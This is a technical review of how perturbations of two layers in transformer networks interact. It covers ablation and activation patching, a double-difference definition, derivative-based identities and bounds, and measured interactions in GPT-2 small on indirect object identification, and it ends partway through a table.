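# Bounds on the interaction between perturbations of two layers in deep networks

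## When do two layers of a network interact?

A deep neural network computes its output in steps called layers, each of which uses what earlier layers produced. To learn what one layer contributes, researchers often disturb it, by deleting or replacing its output, and record how the network's answer changes. After doing this for two layers separately, they may want to estimate the effect of disturbing both by adding the two changes. The sum is correct only if disturbing the first layer doesn't change the effect of disturbing the second. Otherwise the layers interact, and the interaction is the difference between the actual effect of disturbing both and the sum. A bound on the interaction is a number that the size of this difference cannot exceed, ideally one that researchers can compute without disturbing both layers together.

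Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer the computations inside a trained network. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that circuit discovery (finding the set of components responsible for a behaviour), attribution and the evaluation of unlearning all infer a component's contribution by deleting components. Interactions between components introduce an error into every such inference.

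### The transformer block

A transformer language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, passes the vectors through a series of blocks, and converts the result into logits, one score for every token that might come next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each token position as a residual stream. A block consists of an attention part followed by a feed-forward part, or MLP. Each part takes its input from the stream and adds its output, here called a write-in, back to it. At any depth the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and all earlier write-ins. With $x$ for the stream entering a block, $h_i$ for the attention heads and $N$ for normalization, the block computes

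$$z = x + \sum_i h_i(N(x)), \qquad x' = z + \mathrm{MLP}(N(z)).$$

Attention is the only part that moves information from one token position to another. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and key and value vectors at that position and each earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with every key and passes these scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights $p_i$ that sum to one. The head then forms the weighted average of the values, $a = \sum_i p_i v_i$, and multiplies it by an output matrix to get its write-in. The heads of one block run in parallel on the same input, so no head can change another's input. Perturbing two of them can still produce an interaction, because the MLP and every later block take both write-ins as input.

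The MLP works on each position separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

Normalization rescales the stream before either part reads it. In the common root-mean-square form,

$$N(r) = \frac{\gamma \odot r}{\sqrt{\|r\|^2/d + \varepsilon}},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector $r$, $\gamma$ holds one learned scale per entry, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of their account, on the ground that one can fold it into the neighbouring matrices up to a variable scaling. For interactions that scaling matters. It depends on the length of the whole stream, so a change in one write-in rescales everything that the later parts read, including content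 that has nothing to do with the change.

An experiment also needs a readout, a single number used to judge the model. This is usually the difference between two logits. In indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test task, the model receives a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The readout is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

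### Ways of perturbing a component

In activation patching, a researcher saves some of a model's internal activations from a run on one prompt and writes them over the corresponding activations during a run on a second prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Copying a component's activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and measuring the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" shows whether that component handles the landmark. This method does not detect components that only register that the text is English, because both prompts are in English. Patching from a corrupted prompt into a clean one (noising) tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Patching from the clean prompt into the corrupted one (denoising) tests whether the component is sufficient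 to restore it.

Zero-ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It needs no second prompt, but zero has no special meaning in the network, and McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, note that it typically pushes activations outside the range that occurred in training. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, prefer these two methods because they delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. The two methods can give different results in a nonlinear network, because mean ablation measures the effect of the average activation, while resample ablation measures the average effect of many activations.

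Other experiments edit the weights. Suppose a head adds $Wa$ to the stream, where $W$ is its output matrix and $a$ is the weighted average of values. Replacing $W$ by $W(I - uu^\top)$ for some unit vector $u$ then subtracts exactly $(Wu)\langle u, a\rangle$ from the stream. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) uses this weight projection as its main perturbation and shows that, for one component and one input, it has the same effect as overwriting the component's output and recomputing everything downstream. Finally, steering adds a chosen vector to the stream or to a component's output.

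These perturbations differ in size as well as in kind. In an idealized model where contributions simply add, Khemais shows that patching a component changes the readout by the difference between its contributions on the two prompts, while deleting it subtracts its full contribution on the receiving prompt. If the component contributes −0.5 on the receiving prompt and 1 on the donor, patching raises the readout by 1.5 and deletion raises it by 0.5. Ahmad and colleagues put such interventions on a common scale called dose, defined for a pair of prompts with opposite answers. A dose of +1 leaves the component at its own value, 0 puts it midway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 gives it the partner's value. The dose of zero or mean ablation depends on the data, and strong steering goes past −1. Two experiments described as "removing" a component may therefore apply quite different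 doses and find different interactions.

### The interaction as a double difference

Take two perturbations, one per layer, and run the network four times. Let $R_{00}$ be the readout with neither perturbation, $R_{10}$ with the first only, $R_{01}$ with the second only and $R_{11}$ with both. The interaction is

$$I = R_{11} - R_{10} - R_{01} + R_{00}.$$

A two-layer network whose stream is a single number gives a simple example. The input is 1. Layer one adds 1, which makes the stream 2. Layer two adds the square of the stream, 4, so the final stream, which is the readout, is 6. Without layer one, layer two adds only 1, and the readout is 2. Without layer two, the readout is also 2, and without either layer it is 1. The interaction is 1 − 2 − 2 + 6 = 3.

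Deleting either layer alone lowers the readout by 4, from 6 to 2. Adding the two effects gives a predicted fall of 8, to −2, but the readout with both layers deleted is 1, so the prediction is off by 3. Of the 4 that layer two contributes, 3 depend on layer one being present. Deleting either layer removes those 3, so the sum counts them twice.

Deleting two layers can produce an interaction even when both layers are linear. Suppose layer two adds twice what it reads, instead of the square. The readout is 6 with both layers intact, 3 without layer one, 2 without layer two and 1 without either, so the interaction is 1 − 3 − 2 + 6 = 2. The deletions interact because deleting layer two removes what it would have added, and that amount depends on layer one. Steering can produce no interaction even when layer two adds the square. If we add 1 to the output of layer one, layer two or both, the readout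 changes from 6 to 12, 7 or 13 respectively, and the interaction is 13 − 12 − 7 + 6 = 0. It is zero because the vector added at layer two has a fixed size and everything downstream of it is linear.

Whether two layers interact depends on the perturbations as well as on the layers. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the interaction between two fixed changes to the stream vanishes when the downstream computation is affine (a linear map plus a constant) over the relevant range, or more generally when its response to both changes is the sum of its responses to each. A deletion in a later layer is not a fixed change, as the linear example shows, so the theorem must account for this before it can be applied to deletions. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, observes a matching effect in transformers: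 deleting two heads in different layers generally gives a nonzero interaction even if no MLP is touched, because deleting the earlier head changes the later head's input, although a later layer cannot alter what an earlier one computes in the same pass.

The sign of the interaction also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda compare some circuits to logic gates. If an output of 1 needs both A and B, the readout is 1 with both present and 0 in the other three cases, so the interaction is +1. If either A or B is enough, the readout is 0 only when both are missing, and the interaction is −1. The second case resembles the backup heads found in trained models, which take over when another head fails. When both components support the readout, removing both therefore lowers it by less than the sum of the two separate drops if the interaction is positive, and by more if it is negative.

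From here on, interaction means $R_{11} - R_{10} - R_{01} + R_{00}$. Some papers use the opposite sign, and their results are flipped here to match. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures every effect as intact output minus perturbed output and then subtracts the single effects from the joint one, which gives −3 for the two-layer example. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define one quantity with this report's sign, for a component and everything that bypasses it, and another with the opposite sign, for sets of components that they patch together. Khemais uses this report's sign in his theory and the opposite sign in his experiments on a pretrained model.

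### The frozen-activation gap

A second quantity, the frozen-activation gap, often goes by the same name. Suppose we delete a component and predict the new readout by subtracting the component's write-in from the final stream, holding every other component's output at its original value. The gap is the true readout after the deletion minus this prediction. It measures how much the rest of the network responds to the deletion.

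In the two-layer example with the square, freezing layer two means that it goes on adding 4 whatever happens to layer one.

| Deleted | True readout | Prediction with frozen outputs | Frozen-activation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Layer one | 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 | −3 |
| Layer two | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Deleting layer one alone leaves a gap of −3, because layer two then adds 1 instead of 4. Deleting both layers leaves no gap, because no other component remains to respond, but the interaction is still 3. An exact match between the joint deletion and its frozen prediction therefore does not show that the single effects add.

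Khemais uses "interaction" for the gap in his first paper, where he studies a head and the MLP of its own block. In the second he relates it to the double difference. When the readout is a linear function of the final stream, frozen predictions add: the prediction for deleting both layers equals the two single predictions minus the intact readout. Subtracting this from the true joint readout and regrouping the terms gives

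$$\text{joint gap} = \text{gap}_1 + \text{gap}_2 + I.$$

In the example, this equation becomes 0 = −3 + 0 + 3. The joint gap can therefore be small even when individual terms are large, because terms of opposite sign cancel, and a bound on one of the quantities does not necessarily bound the others.

### Derivatives, norms and gains

Bounds on either quantity rest on a few notions from calculus. Let $f$ be a map from vectors to vectors, such as an MLP.

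- The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of first derivatives. It gives the response to a very small change $v$ in the input: $f(x+v) \approx f(x) + J(x)v$.
- The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector: $\|A\| = \max_{v \neq 0} \|Av\| / \|v\|$.
- The Lipschitz constant, or gain, is the largest ratio of output change to input change over a set of inputs: $L = \sup_{x \neq y} \|f(x)-f(y)\| / \|x-y\|$.
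- The second derivative describes how the Jacobian itself changes: $J(x+v) \approx J(x) + D^2f(x)[v]$. A curvature constant $\Lambda$ caps that change: $\|J(x)-J(y)\| \le \Lambda \|x-y\|$.
- The mixed second derivative of the readout is $\partial^2 R/\partial s\,\partial t$, where $s$ and $t$ are the strengths of the two perturbations. Averaged over all strengths from none to full, it equals the interaction.

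The squaring layer has Jacobian $2x$ at $x$ and second derivative 2 everywhere. Its gain is infinite over all real numbers, since $2x$ grows without limit, but its inputs in the example stay between 1 and 2, where its gain is 4. Deleting layer one changes the squaring layer's input by 1, so its output can change by at most 4 × 1 = 4. This bounds both the frozen-activation gap for layer one and the interaction, each of which has a true size of 3. A bound that holds near the activations that occur is called a local bound. Transformers also need local bounds, because the usual dot-product attention has no finite gain over all possible inputs.

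### Why a bound would be useful

Four runs of the network are enough to measure the interaction between two given components, so no bound is needed. Testing every pair takes far more runs. In a search on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 28 blocks, Khemais treated every attention head and every MLP as a candidate, which gave 364 sites and 66,066 pairs. Each pair needs its own joint run for every prompt, and interactions among three or more components require further runs. Gong and colleagues reduce the number of runs by fixing one set of heads and measuring how much each other head's effect grows when that set is removed. The number of runs then grows only in proportion to the number of candidates, but researchers must choose the set in advance.

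With a bound on the interaction, computed from the weights and perhaps a single ordinary run, a researcher would know in advance which single-component effects can be added. The bound must be small compared with those effects. In the two-layer example, each deletion changes the readout by 4, so a bound of 0.1 would justify adding the two effects for most purposes. The bound of 4 derived above is correct but too large to justify adding them. A large bound also does not show that two components interact strongly, because the true interaction may be much smaller. Interactions in trained transformers are sometimes large enough to change which components look important, so a bound's usefulness depends on how close it is to the interactions measured in experiments.

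## How can the interaction be written exactly with derivatives?

Computing the double difference requires the joint run that a bound should replace, and the result doesn't show which parts of the network produced it. Derivatives help with both problems by turning the interaction into an average of products. Each factor in a product belongs to one stretch of the network and can be bounded separately.

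### The double-integral identity

Let $t_1$ and $t_2$, each between 0 and 1, be the strengths of the perturbations to the earlier and later layers. For a deletion, strength $t$ means the component adds only $1-t$ times the output it computes from its current input. Let $R(t_1,t_2)$ be the readout at these strengths. The four runs of the double difference are then the corners of a square, with $R_{00}=R(0,0)$, $R_{10}=R(1,0)$, $R_{01}=R(0,1)$ and $R_{11}=R(1,1)$.

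First hold $t_1$ fixed and turn the second perturbation up from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the change in a smooth function equals the integral of its derivative, so the effect of the second perturbation is

$$E(t_1) = R(t_1,1)-R(t_1,0)=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial R}{\partial t_2}(t_1,t_2)\,dt_2 .$$

The interaction is the amount by which this effect changes as the first perturbation goes from absent to full, $I=E(1)-E(0)$. Applying the same theorem to $E$ gives

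$$I=\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 R}{\partial t_1\,\partial t_2}(t_1,t_2)\,dt_1\,dt_2 .$$

Khemais proves this identity for ablations in two different blocks of a transformer. The square has area one, so the double integral is the average of the mixed second derivative over all pairs of strengths.

In the two-layer example from the previous section, where layer two adds the square of the stream, the stream after layer one is $2-t_1$. The readout is

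$$R(t_1,t_2)=(2-t_1)+(1-t_2)(2-t_1)^2 .$$

Differentiating in $t_2$ gives $-(2-t_1)^2$, and differentiating that in $t_1$ gives the mixed derivative, $2(2-t_1)$. Its integral over the square is 3, which matches the double difference. The mixed derivative falls from 4 at the intact network to 2 when layer one is removed, so using only its value at the intact network would overestimate the interaction by a third.

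The error from using a single point can be larger in trained models. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies attribution patching, which predicts the effect of patching one component from the gradient of the readout instead of running the patched network. The paper adds a second-order term, computed from the second derivative at the unpatched activation. This term reduced the error on the five most important components in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. In the other, IOI on the small language model Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47% of the range of true effects. Dividing the patch into five steps and recomputing the derivatives at each one reduced the error to 18%. The correction uses the second derivative along a single patch, but a mixed derivative taken at one point can be inaccurate for the same reason.

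The integral depends only on the corner values, so researchers can use any smooth interpolation between them. For example, if the deletion of layer two grows as $t_2^2$ instead of $t_2$, the integrand becomes $4t_2(2-t_1)$ and the integral is still 3. Khemais scales the whole change in a block's output. When a researcher deletes only a head, that change consists of the head's write-in and the response of the block's own MLP. Khemais's general formula includes this response, but his comment on the head-only case equates the change with the head's write-in, which is correct only if the MLP's output doesn't change. The identity still holds, but a bound that uses the size of the change must include the MLP's response.

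The identity also requires a readout with continuous second derivatives. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the usual parts of a transformer satisfy this, because softmax, the activation functions GeLU and SiLU, and normalization with a positive $\varepsilon$ are all smooth. The activation function ReLU, which outputs its input when this is positive and 0 otherwise, does not satisfy it because it has a kink at 0. Suppose the readout is $\max(0,\,t_1+t_2-1)$. It equals 1 with both perturbations at full strength and 0 at the other three corners, so the interaction is 1. But the mixed derivative is 0 wherever it exists, so integrating it would give 0. The double difference remains valid for networks with ReLU.

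### Two changes at the same point in the stream

The simplest case has two fixed changes, $a$ and $b$, to the same stream vector $z$. Deleting two heads of one block is an example, because neither deletion alters what the other head would have written. Let $\Psi$ be the map from the stream at this point to the readout, so that $R(t_1,t_2)=\Psi(z+t_1a+t_2b)$. Differentiating once in each strength gives $a^\top\nabla^2\Psi\,b$, where the Hessian $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The identity becomes

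$$I=a^\top\bar H\,b,\qquad |I|\le \|a\|\,\|b\|\,\max_{P}\|\nabla^2\Psi\| ,$$

where $P$ is the parallelogram with corners $z$, $z+a$, $z+b$ and $z+a+b$, and $\bar H$ is the average of the Hessian over $P$. If the stream is the number 2, both changes add 1 and the readout is the square of the stream, the double difference is 16 − 9 − 9 + 4 = 2. The Hessian of the square is 2 everywhere, so the formula also gives 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.

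Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the identity and the bound for a component and its bypass, meaning everything that reaches the stream at that point without passing through the component. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the incoming stream and the block's other heads. Here $a$ is the change in the component's output when one prompt replaces another, and $b$ is the change in the bypass. The four runs combine the component's output from either prompt with the bypass from either prompt. The bound is small when the prompts are so similar that $a$ and $b$ are both small. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the activations of six heads with different roles in IOI step by step from one prompt's value to the other's, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The formula predicts this if $b$ stays fixed and the average curvature changes little along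 the way.

The interaction vanishes if either change is zero or if $\Psi$ responds to the two changes additively on $P$. Neither condition requires $\Psi$ to be differentiable. When it is, the formula shows that the interaction can also vanish because positive curvature in one part of $P$ cancels negative curvature in another, or because $\bar H b$ is perpendicular to $a$ even though the network curves strongly in other directions. The bound is no smaller in either case, because it uses the largest curvature at any point of $P$ in any direction.

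Hand-built transformers often respond additively to changes. Tracr, for example, compiles small programs into transformer weights and gives each program variable its own part of the stream, perpendicular to the others. Two changes can then interact only if some later operation uses both, for example by comparing two counts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 compiled programs from a benchmark for circuit discovery. In 99 of them, the interaction was below $10^{-5}$ for every component and pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output. Methods that assume additive effects will therefore tend to do better on such benchmarks than on trained models.

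### When the later component reads the earlier change

Two perturbations in different layers require one more step, because the earlier one changes the input of the later component. Let $x(t_1)$ be the stream that enters the later layer, $B(x)$ what that layer normally adds, and $\mu(x)$ the part of this that the second perturbation removes at full strength. The stream after the layer is

$$y=x+B(x)-t_2\,\mu(x),$$

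and the readout is $\Phi(y)$, where $\Phi$ stands for all remaining layers and the final conversion to a number.

Increasing $t_2$ changes the readout at the rate $-D\Phi(y)\,\mu(x)$, where $D\Phi$ is the first derivative of $\Phi$. Both factors depend on $t_1$, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\frac{\partial^2R}{\partial t_1\partial t_2}= \underbrace{-D\Phi(y)\big[D\mu(x)\,\dot x\big]}_{\text{moving write-in}}\;\underbrace{-\,D^2\Phi(y)\big[\mu(x),\,\dot y\big]}_{\text{later curvature}} .$$

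Here $\dot x$ and $\dot y$ are the rates at which $x$ and $y$ change with $t_1$. The moving write-in term arises because the later component now receives a different input, so deleting that component removes a different vector. The later curvature term arises because both changes are present in the stream after the later layer, and the map from there to the readout is curved.

The kind of perturbation determines $D\mu$. Replacing the later component's output with a fixed vector $c$ removes $\mu(x)=h(x)-c$, where $h(x)$ is the component's normal output. Since $c$ is constant, $D\mu=Dh$ for zero, mean and resample ablation. These ablations can still produce different interactions because $c$ affects both $\mu$ and the point at which one evaluates $\Phi$. Steering adds the same vector regardless of the component's input, so $D\mu=0$ and only the later curvature term remains.

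Four versions of the two-layer example separate the two terms. In each version, both layers receive the same kind of perturbation, and the readout is either the final stream or its square.

| Perturbation of each layer | Readout | Moving write-in | Later curvature | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Final stream | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Adding 1 to its output | Final stream | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion | Square of final stream | 16.8 | 12.2 | 29 |
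| Adding 1 to its output | Square of final stream | 0 | 12 | 12 |

In the last row, the readout is 36 with neither addition, 144 with the first, 49 with the second and 169 with both, so the interaction is 169 − 144 − 49 + 36 = 12. The number added at layer two is the same in every run, and the interaction comes entirely from the squaring afterwards.

Khemais's discussion of the mixed derivative omits this possibility. He observes that editing the earlier block changes the input at which the later block's removed write-in must be evaluated, and concludes that bounding the mixed derivative reduces, to leading order, to bounding the Jacobian of the blocks between the two layers. The second and fourth rows of the table are a counterexample. In both, the same perturbations act on the same layers with no blocks in between, but one interaction is 0 and the other is 12. The later curvature term is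 also not of higher order, because both terms are proportional to the size of the earlier change and to the strength of the later perturbation.

A complete bound therefore has more ingredients. Let $\|a\|$ be the size of the earlier change and $G$ the gain of the blocks in between. For the later layer, let $G_2$ be the gain from its input to the stream after it, $L_\mu$ the gain of $\mu$ and $M$ the largest size of $\mu$. Let $L_\Phi$ and $\Lambda_\Phi$ be the gain and the curvature constant of everything afterwards. If all of these hold over the streams that occur as the strengths vary, then

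$$|I|\le \|a\|\,G\,\big(L_\Phi L_\mu+\Lambda_\Phi\,M\,G_2\big).$$

Khemais's reduction covers the factor $G$. When $\Phi$ is linear, that is enough apart from the gains $L_\Phi$ and $L_\mu$. $\Phi$ is linear in his small synthetic-task transformers if the later ablation is in the last block, because they have no final normalization. But in his three measured pairs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at least three blocks follow the later component, and their curvature contributes to the interaction.

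Zhang and Wang provide some evidence that the later curvature matters in practice. For individual MLP neurons, they compared the second derivative of the readout with that of the neuron's own activation function. The two differed by factors of 2 to 66 in three model families and had a correlation of 0.04. Correcting attribution patching with the neuron's own curvature led to errors above 750%, worse than no correction. These results don't measure the interaction between two components, but they show that a single component's own curvature is a poor guide to the curvature of the path from that component to the readout.

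The expansion also explains why the sign of an interaction is hard to predict. The moving write-in term depends on the direction of the earlier change when it reaches the later component, and on how that component's output responds to that direction. Khemais points out that the two single effects don't contain this information, so neither their sum nor their product should determine the sign. The later curvature term also depends on direction, which strengthens his argument. The sign of the sum correctly predicted the interaction's sign in two of his three Qwen pairs, but three pairs are too few to test any rule.

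Mixed derivatives take less computation than running every pair. Zhang and Wang state that the number of Hessian-vector products (extra backward passes that give second derivatives) needed to measure the terms between components grows with the square of the number of components. Fewer are enough if every component has its own strength $t_i$. Differentiating the gradient again with respect to one strength gives that component's mixed derivatives with all the others, so $n$ components need about $n$ extra backward passes. These passes give the derivatives only at the intact network, whereas the interaction is the average of the mixed derivative over the square of strengths.

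### More than two perturbations

With $k$ perturbations, let $R_S$ be the readout when exactly those in the set $S$ are present. The interaction of a group $T$ is the alternating sum

$$I_T=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}R_S ,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of perturbations in $S$. For a single perturbation this is its own effect, and for two it is the double difference. For three it is

$$R_{123}-R_{12}-R_{13}-R_{23}+R_1+R_2+R_3-R_\emptyset .$$

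Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the total effect of all $k$ perturbations is the sum of the single effects and the interactions of all groups of two or more. The proof uses inclusion-exclusion, summing the terms for all groups and adding up the coefficients of each run. A run with at least one perturbation but missing $m\ge1$ of them has total coefficient $(1-1)^m=0$, so only the fully perturbed run and the intact run remain.

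There are $2^k-k-1$ groups with at least two members: one for two perturbations, four for three and 57 for six. For the 26 heads of the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, there are 67,108,837. Applying the fundamental theorem of calculus once per perturbation expresses each of them as an integral,

$$I_T=\int_{[0,1]^{|T|}}\frac{\partial^{|T|}R}{\prod_{i\in T}\partial t_i}\,\prod_{i\in T}dt_i ,$$

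with all perturbations outside $T$ at strength 0.

Higher-order terms can be large even when the effects of every pair appear to add. Suppose any one of three components is enough to produce a readout of 1, and the readout falls to 0 only when all three are deleted. Deleting one or two changes nothing, so all single effects and pairwise interactions are 0, and the three-way interaction is −1. *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) develops terms of this kind for arbitrary functions. In a post about that work, MacLeod and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects French text. Replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English word hardly changes the classifier's output, but replacing every word does change it.

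One way to check for interactions is to delete a whole set of components together and compare the effect with the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. This takes only one joint run. A difference means that some components in the set interact, but agreement doesn't rule out interactions, because they can cancel.

Bounds on pairs can also bound larger groups. Ba, Melnyk and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms*, prove that if the mixed derivative of a pair is zero everywhere in the region, then so is every group term that contains the pair. They also bound the terms by derivatives of lower order. For strengths between 0 and 1, the interaction of a group of $k$ is at most $2^{k-2}$ times the largest mixed second derivative of any pair in it. For a group of three, this holds because the group term equals the interaction of the first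 two with the third deleted, minus their interaction with the third intact, and each of these is at most the largest mixed derivative.

The derivative must be small over the whole cube of strengths, including where the other perturbations are present. In the example with three interchangeable components, any two have an interaction of 0 when the third is intact and −1 when it has been removed.

For the total error of adding single effects, a similar argument avoids the group terms altogether. Apply the perturbations one after another. The effect of perturbation $i$ at its turn differs from its effect alone by a sum of pairwise interactions, one with each perturbation $j$ that came before it, evaluated with those before $j$ already present. Adding up these differences gives

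$$\Big|R_{\text{all}}-R_\emptyset-\sum_i(R_i-R_\emptyset)\Big|\le\sum_{i<j}\max\left|\frac{\partial^2R}{\partial t_i\,\partial t_j}\right| ,$$

with the maximum over the whole cube. For the 26 IOI heads this requires 325 pairwise bounds. Each must hold however many of the other heads are missing, which is a stronger demand than a bound for one pair in an otherwise intact network.

### Same-block and cross-layer terms

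Khemais uses a similar decomposition for the frozen-activation gap. Suppose a researcher ablates components in several layers, and the readout is a linear function of the final stream. Then

$$\text{joint gap}=\sum_l \text{gap}_l+R_\times ,$$

where $\text{gap}_l$ is the gap that results from ablating only the chosen components in layer $l$. The remainder $R_\times$ is the true joint effect minus the sum of the true effects of the separate layers. With two affected layers, $R_\times$ is the interaction $I$, and the equation is the one from the previous section. With more layers, it is the sum of all the group terms among them. It is always zero if all ablated components are in one layer.

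Khemais calls $\text{gap}_l$ the same-block term and states that it is zero at any depth if the ablated components in layer $l$ are all MLPs. This conflicts with his first paper's definition of the frozen prediction, in which every surviving component keeps its original output, including those in later layers. Deleting an early MLP changes the inputs to later layers, so the true readout generally differs from this prediction. If both layers in the two-layer example are MLPs, deleting layer one leaves a gap of −3. The statement does hold for a block that feeds the readout directly.

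The proof uses a different prediction, which freezes only the components of the ablated block and lets the later layers recompute. Using this as the definition would fix the statement. Each $\text{gap}_l$ would then be a same-block effect, passed on to the readout by the later layers. The joint gap would also change, but $R_\times$ would not, because it compares only true readouts. Under the original definition, the name "same-block" is misleading because $\text{gap}_l$ also includes the responses of all later layers.

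Khemais measured the decomposition on five four-layer transformers trained on a synthetic recall task. He used 18 sets of components that spanned at least two layers, with 80 pairs of inputs for each set. The median size of $R_\times$ was 0.59 logits, about twice that of the summed same-block terms (0.31) or the joint gap (0.30). $R_\times$ and the same-block sum often had opposite signs. For a pair of heads in layers 1 and 2 of one network, the median same-block sum was 3.85 logits and the median joint gap only 0.11, because $R_\times$ cancelled almost all of the same-block sum. Bounding the same-block terms alone would therefore not be enough to predict the joint gap.

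### The choice of reference

Every term in these decompositions depends on what counts as unperturbed and on what replaces a deleted output. Suppose the readout is the product of two components' outputs, both equal to 3. Replacing the outputs with 0 gives an interaction of 9 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 9. Replacing them with 2, which might be their average over a set of prompts, gives 9 − 6 − 6 + 4 = 1. The network and prompt are the same, but the results differ because the mixed derivative with respect to the two outputs, which is 1 everywhere, is integrated over a 3 by 3 square in the first case and a 1 by 1 square in the second.

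Decompositions relative to a fixed reference point are called anchored, and *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) traces them to at least 1969. The main alternative, the ANOVA decomposition, averages over a distribution of inputs instead of using one reference point. Ba and colleagues show that each ANOVA term is the average of the corresponding anchored terms over all reference points. For the product of $x$ and $y$, the anchored interaction is $(x-c_1)(y-c_2)$ for a reference point $(c_1,c_2)$, and the ANOVA interaction is $(x-\bar x)(y-\bar y)$, where the bars denote means.

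ANOVA assumes that the inputs vary independently, but the outputs of two layers on the same prompt usually do not. MacLeod and colleagues allow for this dependence. Their interaction for the product $xy$ is $(x-\bar x)(y-\bar y)$ minus the covariance of $x$ and $y$, so it measures how far the combination on this prompt departs from what is typical. The same issue arises in resample ablation when researchers choose donor prompts. The interaction can differ depending on whether both replacement outputs come from one donor prompt, which preserves their correlation, or from two different ones, which removes it.

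Some attribution methods weight the mixed derivative differently. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) defines the joint contribution of two inputs by integrating the mixed derivative along a path on which all inputs change together. The weight is greatest a little over a third of the way from the baseline and falls to zero at both ends. For the product $xy$ and a straight path from zero, this method assigns a quarter of $xy$ to each of the two mixed terms and the remaining half to the inputs individually. The double difference with the same baseline assigns all of $xy$ to the interaction. A bound on one quantity is not automatically a bound on the other, even though both integrate the same derivative.

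## How large are interactions in trained transformers?

Measured interactions range from a few thousandths of a logit to more than two logits. Both extremes come from GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Researchers often study this combination because Wang and colleagues mapped the responsible heads in 2023, which lets them compare an interaction with the roles of the heads involved.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and a label such as L9H9 means head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero. The published circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads. Duplicate Token, Previous Token and Induction heads detect which name occurs twice. S-Inhibition heads use this information to make three Name Mover heads attend less to the repeated name, and the Name Movers copy the other name to the output. Two Negative Name Movers push the output towards the wrong name. Eight Backup Name Movers affect the output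 mainly when the Name Movers are missing.

### One head and the rest of the model

Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of 1,000 IOI prompts with a prompt containing three different names. For each head, they inserted its output from the IOI prompt into the run on the three-name prompt (denoising), and replaced its output in the IOI run with its output from the three-name prompt (noising). The loss from noising minus the gain from denoising is the interaction between the head and everything that bypasses it.

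Inserting the Name Mover L9H9 raises the logit difference by 2.575, the largest increase among the 144 heads, but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest decrease. The interaction is −2.281, so nearly all of the effect measured by insertion disappears when the rest of the model is working normally.

The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Inserting their outputs into the three-name run has almost no effect, because the later heads that would use the information are not active there. Removing them from the IOI run lowers the logit difference. All nine of these heads are in the top 26 when heads are ranked by the effect of removal, but only one is when they are ranked by the effect of insertion.

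The result depends strongly on the second prompt. With three-name prompts, the rank correlation between the two measures across all heads is 0.509. It rises to 0.919 if the second prompt only swaps the two names, and to 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task where one word changes between singular and plural. This fits the roughly linear growth of the interaction as a head's patch moves away from its original value. The rankings would be identical if there were no interactions, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how large the interactions are. The correlation is even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a task where the model must complete a range of years with a later year.

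### Removing groups of heads

In the same study, replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and replacing those of the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Replacing all 144 lowered it by 3.68, which is less than replacing the circuit alone, and the same was true on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The interaction between the two groups is +2.52. The original outputs of the 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs have been replaced.

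The effects of smaller groups and single heads also change in this way. In the table, a positive drop means the head helps the model, and the interaction is the first drop minus the second.

| Removed | Removed as well | Drop with the second intact | Drop with the second removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 heads outside the circuit | 26 circuit heads | 1.44 | −1.08 | +2.52 |
| Backup L10H2 | Name Movers | 0.05 | 0.31 | −0.26 |
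| Backup L11H2 | Name Movers | −0.36 | 0.24 | −0.60 |
| Negative Name Mover L10H7 | Name Movers | −1.25 | 0.27 | −1.52 |
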